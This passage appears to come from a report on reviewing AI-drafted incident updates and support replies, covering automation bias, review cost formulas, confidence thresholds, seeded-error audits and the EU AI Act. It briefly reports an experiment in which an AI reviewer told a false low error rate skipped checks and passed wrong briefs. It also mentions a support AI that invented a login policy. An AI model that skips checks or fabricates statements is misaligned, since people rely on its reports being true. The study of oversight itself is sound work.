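An automatic verdict can also change how carefully the reviewer reads. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds half of the errors in a team's drafts. The team adds a checker that finds 40% of them, and someone corrects those before the review. If the reviewer still finds half of the remaining errors, the team catches 70% in total. If the reviewer sees a green tick on the draft, reads less carefully and finds only a quarter of them, the total is 55%. If the reviewer finds fewer than one in six, the team catches fewer errors than without the checker.

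Nobody has measured how far reviewers of incident drafts relax in this way, but two studies give reason to expect it. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students missed far more events when they had an aid that usually announced them. In the Microsoft study, people who saw the ticks were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

AI reviewers can also check less when told that errors are rare. In another part of Lijo's experiment, 12 of 40 briefs were wrong. When Lijo gave the reviewing model the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 wrong ones. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error.

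Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but the warning barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and seven wrong briefs passed review.

This behaviour partly followed from the instructions. Lijo had counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worth the time only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong (27 minutes divided by 600). At 3%, skipping the full check was sensible. The experiment shows how a false statement about reliability can lead a checker to skip checks it would do well, though it doesn't show how people behave. A drafting tool shouldn't tell its reviewer, human or AI, that the draft is probably fine.

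An approval screen could instead show exactly what the software did, for example "Compared three statements with 41 messages; did not look for missing information". It could show the checker's objections but no ticks, so a draft without objections looks the same as one that nobody has checked. It could also hide the objections until the reviewer has formed a view, as in the choose-first version of the meal experiment. These designs are reasonable but untested for incident drafts.

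### The payment incident with these aids

The communications lead is reviewing this draft: "A database failover caused 4% of European card payments to fail. We have switched back to the main database and informed affected customers." Different aids would help the lead find different problems in it.

| Problem | Aid most likely to expose it | How the lead could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft states Priya's guess as the cause | A link to Priya's message | They see the word "failover" and read no further |
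| Nobody in the channel mentions informing customers | A sentence without a source link | The software links to a loosely related message |
| The switch sounds like a fix, but payments are still failing | A question about what the draft assumes | They pick an answer without opening the channel |
| The draft leaves out the stuck refunds | A list of facts from the channel, checked one by one | The checker treats refunds as a minor detail |

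Separate fields would help with the first problem if the model left the cause blank, and with the third if "Current status" had its own field. An ordinary AI judge would probably flag the claim about customers, because nothing in the channel supports it, but would be much less likely to notice the refunds.

The lead doesn't need all of these aids at once, and an approval screen with all of them would be as hard to read as the channel. If the lead has only a few minutes, they could start by writing down what readers need to know, before opening the draft: whether payments work, who has lost money, and when the next update is due. They would then see that the draft covers none of these properly, even if they hadn't yet heard about the refunds. Next, they could open the link for the cause and look for any sentences without links.

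The channel still can't show whether Tom's switch took effect or whether someone emailed customers without mentioning it. The lead has to ask Tom and the support team. If neither replies in time, the lead can delete both claims and post the rest.

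## Deciding what needs approval and testing the reviewers

A person who approves a draft spends time on it, sometimes delays it, and may still miss its errors. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of drafts that are wrong | 5% |
| *d* | Share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches | 40% |
| *L* | Average loss from posting a wrong draft | $200 or $20 |
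| *r* | Cost of reviewing one draft | $1.50 |
| *f* | Share of correct drafts that the reviewer needlessly rewrites | 5% |
| *w* | Cost of each needless rewrite | $5 |

The values are invented, but $1.50 covers two minutes of an agent's time at $45 an hour, and the 40% detection rate is between those of the BMJ's reviewers and the CSIRO participants who had the full article.

Without review, wrong drafts cost the team an average of *pL* per draft. With review, it still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* to the errors that reviewers miss. It also pays *r* to have each draft read and (1 − *p*)*fw* for needless rewrites. Review therefore pays when

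*pdL* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*fw*

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.50 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 5, or about $1.74 per draft. If a posted error costs $200, review prevents 0.05 × 0.40 × 200 = $4.00 of losses per draft and is worth the money. If an error costs $20, review prevents only $0.40 of losses, less than a quarter of what it costs. Review breaks even when an error costs about $87.

Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of these and post the other 30. The team spends about $1,740 on review. At $200 per error, this prevents $4,000 in losses, but the errors that get through still cost $6,000.

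The formula assumes that reviewers catch expensive errors as often as cheap ones, that correcting an error before posting costs nothing extra, and that reviewers add no mistakes of their own. It also treats *p* and *d* as unrelated, although people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If a better model gets only 1% of drafts wrong, the break-even loss rises from $87 to about $437. If the detection rate then falls to 25%, the break-even loss rises to about $700.

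High stakes alone don't justify an approval step, because a reviewer who catches nothing prevents no losses, however large *L* is.

Review can also delay a message that people are waiting for. Suppose every minute without an update during the payment outage brings four support calls, at $5 each. A three-minute review then costs an extra $60, and the break-even loss rises to about $3,100. Telling every customer that their payments are safe when they aren't could easily cost more than that, but giving the wrong time for the next update probably wouldn't.

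Lijo calculates a similar threshold for a checker who can choose how long to search. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to fix, and 600 to deal with after posting, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A team that is unsure of its error rate should guess high, because guessing low can waste more time. In Lijo's example, if more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong, a checker who thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time spent on the extra errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about seven.

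### Rules for incidents and tickets

Nobody can estimate *L* to the dollar for each message, but it depends mainly on who reads the text, whether the team can take it back, and what people do because of it. These rules are a reasonable starting point:

| Text | What makes an error cheap or expensive | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incident title | A delay is worse than an imprecise title | Post at once, correct later |
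| Private summary for a newcomer | One reader, who may follow a wrong lead | Show at once, marked as unreviewed |
| Running summary | The response team can correct it, but newcomers rely on it | Post with undo, check at each handover |
| Status update for staff | Support agents repeat it to customers | Approve first |
| Public status update | Many readers, and often no way to delete it | Approve first, with a backup reviewer |
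| Post-incident report | Decides what engineers repair, but isn't urgent | Check every claim against the record |
| Work note | A few colleagues, who can ask questions | Post with undo, audit a sample |
| Reply to a requester | Nobody can unsend it | Approve first if it affects money, access or data, otherwise audit a sample |
| Resolution note | The requester may see it, and the software may reuse it | Approve first |
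| Knowledge article | Many readers over months | Approve first, after trying the steps |

The rule for replies depends on their content because a service desk sends so many. If a wrong answer about booking a meeting room leads only to one more message, reading every such answer in advance is a poor use of an agent's time. An agent should, however, check any instruction to delete a mailbox before it is sent. Software can sort replies by the action they recommend, but it will misclassify some, so the audits should include replies that it classed as harmless.

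Text that only colleagues read can still cause harm. An answer on an internal forum at Meta led to a data exposure when an employee acted on it. A team should therefore require approval for any draft that tells someone to change a live system, even if only one colleague will see it.

Reviewers also need enough time to apply the rules. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) says that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time available. An agent with 90 minutes for 120 drafts can spend 45 seconds reading each one, or two minutes each on only 45 of them.

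Naito's paper is theoretical, but it cites evidence from patent offices. After promotions that gave them less time per application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito is mainly concerned with institutions that can't control how much people submit to them. A company has an easier remedy because it can switch off some of its suggested drafts.

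### Choosing which drafts to review

For each type of text, a team can review every draft, a random sample, or the drafts with the lowest model confidence. The next table compares these options for 1,000 drafts, using the values from the first example. It assumes that the fifth of drafts with the lowest confidence contains half of the wrong drafts, and that reviewers catch 40% of the errors in the drafts they read.

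| Drafts reviewed | Errors caught | Errors posted | Total cost if an error costs $20 | If it costs $50 | If it costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| A random fifth | 4 | 46 | $1,270 | $2,650 | $9,550 |
| The least confident fifth | 10 | 40 | $1,140 | $2,340 | $8,340 |
| All | 20 | 30 | $2,340 | $3,240 | $7,740 |

The cheapest option depends on the loss per error. At $20, the team should review nothing. At $50, it should review only the least confident fifth of drafts, and at $200 it should review everything, because even the confident drafts contain enough errors to justify reading them. The cheapest option changes from no review to partial review at about $34 per error, and from partial to full review at about $139.

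Random review is never the cheapest option here, and it prevents few errors, however large the loss from each one. It is useful for measuring how often drafts are wrong, including those with high model confidence. A team can get the same information without delaying any drafts by checking a random sample after posting.

Posting with an undo button relies on readers to notice errors. Suppose they notice half of them, and correcting each one quickly avoids half of its loss. At $200 per error, this saves $2.50 per draft before the cost of the corrections. Reviewing every draft saves $2.26 per draft after its costs. Undo may therefore work as well as review for a running summary that engineers read closely, but it would save almost nothing on an emailed reply.

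An undo button also reverses only what the software controls. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. By the model's assessment, restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35. The researchers also describe another run, in which an agent renamed an account in a company's chat system. Restoring the agent's state would not have changed the name back. Similarly, removing a wrong summary from the incident channel doesn't recall emails it has already triggered.

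### Reviewing by the model's confidence

Reviewing the least confident drafts works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence as a percentage.

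The researchers then simulated a simple rule: accept the verdict if the confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise send the case to a person. If *c* is the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* the accuracy of those verdicts, and *h* the accuracy of human review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, an arrangement had to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of its final verdicts were right. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own:

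| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of verdicts accepted without review (calculated) | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest human accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Both systems met the target, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work. Sonnet 5 was better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong verdicts, so the cases above its threshold contained fewer errors. If you pick one right and one wrong verdict at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Neither system's confidence is a strong signal, since guessing would give 50%.

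The comparison depends on the target and on how finely a system grades its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence values and met the target only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

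They also assumed, without testing anyone, that human review gives the right result in 90% of cases. That is generous for drafts. If half the drafts a reviewer gets are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40% of those and leaves the good ones alone, 70% end up right. That would be just enough for Sonnet 5's arrangement but too little for GPT-5.4's.

A draft is also more complex than a verdict. One confidence score for a whole status update doesn't show which sentence is doubtful, and the score won't necessarily be lower if the model has overlooked the stuck refunds. A team can test the method by auditing a few hundred of its own drafts and comparing the error rates at different confidence levels. It should then leave a margin when it sets its threshold. When the researchers set thresholds to meet the target exactly on the first half of the cases, only 46% of the arrangements passed on the second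 half, across all the targets they tried. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% passed.

### Measuring the detection rate

A team needs its own value for *d*, which it can't get from acceptance rates, edit rates or a count of the errors that reviewers correct.

Naito points out that an organisation sees only the errors it detects. In *V* drafts, reviewers catch *Vpd* errors and miss another *Vp*(1 − *d*). In the example of 1,000 drafts, the team sees 20 errors and posts 30. If the number of drafts doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, the team still sees 20 but posts 80. A manager who watches the number of corrections would not notice the increase in posted errors.

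An audit estimates how many errors reviewers missed. Someone who didn't approve the drafts checks a random sample of posted ones against the source record. Suppose reviewers corrected real errors in 20 of 1,000 drafts, and an auditor finds 6 wrong drafts in a sample of 200 from the other 980. At that 3% error rate, about 29 of the 980 would be wrong. The estimated detection rate is 20 / (20 + 29), or about 40%.

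This estimate is rough. With 6 errors in 200 drafts, the true share could plausibly be from 1.4% to 6.4%, which would put the detection rate between about 24% and 60%. Auditors also miss errors. If this one found only two-thirds of them, the detection rate was about 31%.

An audit that finds no errors can also help a team decide whether to stop reviewing a type of draft. Lijo calculates that a team must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. If the true rate were 0.85%, this would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. The result applies only to the model and type of draft audited, so the team may have to repeat the audit when the vendor next updates the model.

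Seeded errors measure *d* more directly, because the team knows where they are. Someone takes a draft that has been carefully checked and found correct, then makes one change, such as replacing "4% of payments" with "40%" or deleting the sentence about refunds. The test should include omissions as well as distortions and fabrications. A reviewer passes only by finding the planted error, so rejecting the draft for its tone doesn't count.

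If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Smaller groups of errors give much less precise estimates. If ten of the errors were omissions and reviewers caught two, the interval for omissions would run from about 6% to 51%. These intervals assume that each test is independent, so they are too narrow if five reviewers did ten tests each and differ a lot in skill.

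Fifty tests may still be enough to make the decision. In the cost example, if a posted error costs $200, review saves money as long as reviewers catch at least 17% of errors, and the whole interval is above 17%. If an error costs $100, they have to catch 35%, which falls inside the interval, so the team needs more tests before it can decide.

### Running a seeded test safely

Reviewers who catch 40% of seeded errors approve the other 60%. If the software treats those approvals as real, it will send false messages to customers. It therefore has to recognise every seeded draft and block it after review, whether or not the reviewer approved it. It can then show the reviewer what was wrong and offer the correct version for approval.

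A planted error can still get past that block in ways that are easy to overlook. A reviewer may copy a sentence into a chat before clicking, or the drafting tool may use the approved text as a source for its next reply. The reviewer may also believe the error and tell a colleague that 40% of payments are failing. The software should reveal the error immediately after the decision and keep seeded text out of every other system. Using copies of old tickets whose only recipient is a test address is safer still.

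A live outage is a bad time to test reviewers by planting errors in drafts, and an incident team handles too few drafts for this to work. If an outage produces 12 drafts and one in 200 contains a planted error, a team would need more than 800 outages to collect 50 results. The team can instead replay past incidents in a training session, showing reviewers the channel as it stood at, for example, 14:15 and giving them two minutes to approve or reject a draft. People probably check more carefully in a drill, so the results are likely to overestimate how many errors they would catch in a real outage.

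At the same rate of one seeded error in 200 drafts, ten agents on a busy service desk who each approve 120 drafts a day would see 50 seeded errors in a little over eight working days. Adding 50 seeded errors to 1,000 drafts would be quicker, but it would almost double the share of wrong drafts. Reviewers who meet more errors tend to look harder, so the test would overstate the share of errors they catch in normal work.

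Agents should know about the tests before they begin, because those who discover secret tests may spend their effort spotting the tests rather than checking the drafts. A manager can explain that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which drafts, and that reviewers will learn about each error straight away. The manager can also explain what the software records and who sees the results. Knowing about the tests may make people more careful for a while, although knowing about the study made no measurable difference in the 1997 trial with medical reviewers.

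The team should use the results to change the tool, the workload or the rules. Ten tests are far too few to rank agents, and agents who fear for their jobs may reject every draft that looks slightly unusual. This would improve *d* but also increase *f*, so the team should record how many correct drafts agents reject during the test.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Together they catch 64%, provided that an objection from either one stops the draft. But people often overlook the same errors. If *m* is the miss rate and *k* the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

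*m*² + *km*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss the same 48%, so the pair catches 52%. With a correlation of 1, the pair catches 40%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Whether the second review saves more than it costs can depend on this difference. At the earlier prices, a second review of 1,000 drafts costs about $1,700. If an error costs $200, the second reviewer prevents a further $2,400 of losses when the reviewers are independent, but only $1,200 when their correlation is 0.5.

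Each person may also read less carefully because someone else is checking. If both detection rates fall to 23%, the pair catches about 41% of errors even if their misses are independent, which is about what a sole reviewer would catch.

A team can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same 50 seeded errors and counting how many neither finds. If each reviewer misses 60% and their misses are independent, about 18 errors would get past both. If 25 get past both, the pair catches only half. The overlap will probably be smaller if the reviewers have different information and neither sees the other's decision. For the payment update, one reviewer could compare the draft with the incident channel while the other asks the support team what customers have been told.

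### Who answers for an approved error

Customers will generally hold the company responsible for a false message, whoever clicked "Approve". When Cursor's support system invented a login policy, a co-founder apologised. EU law takes a similar approach to the duties of a deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, when a company uses a system, employees who act under its instructions are not separate deployers. Who pays compensation and whether an employer can discipline someone depend on other laws and on contracts.

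Within the company, it is fair to hold reviewers responsible for checks they could reasonably have made. A communications lead who had the channel open and ten minutes to spare should have noticed that payments were still failing. An agent with 45 seconds per draft and no access to the emails support had sent couldn't have known whether a customer had received one. Whoever set that workload and decided what the screen shows is more responsible for the error than the agent.

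Naito borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from earlier research to describe a person who takes the blame for an automated system without real control over it. An approval step can easily put a reviewer in that position, because the log records their name and the time they clicked but not the conditions they worked in. Before recording who approved a draft, a company should make sure the reviewer can open the source record, has time to read it, and can reject the draft without being criticised for the delay.

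### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of "automation bias", especially when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

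Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after being warned or trained. A company could comply fully with the article's awareness provisions and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

The law goes further for remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a camera. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before a company acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Separate verification matters because a colleague who only confirms an earlier approval adds little.

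Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and it doesn't apply to those yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

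Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Ordinary incident summaries almost certainly fall outside Article 14. The closest high-risk category covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists "trouble tickets management" as an example of what the category excludes. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is included. The 2026 regulation supports this reading, since under it systems intended only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience have no safety function.

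The Commission's examples are based on draft guidelines that were open for public consultation until 23 June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026). Some of the high-risk examples closely resemble ones that are not high-risk. For instance, a system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. A power company whose incident summaries guide such decisions should take legal advice.

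The same tool can also have more than one use. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists AI for managing workers among the high-risk uses. Software that drafts ticket replies isn't in that category, but a feature added to it that uses AI to score agents on the errors they miss might be.

Some duties already apply to ordinary tools. Companies that use AI must take steps to help their staff understand it, although the law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required them to label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This probably covers a tax authority's notice that its filing system is down, but not an online shop's outage message.

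The company can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission defines such a review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and says that superficial checks such as correcting the spelling don't count. If a tax official clicked "Approve" without reading the notice, it would not qualify for the exemption, even though the log would contain an approval.
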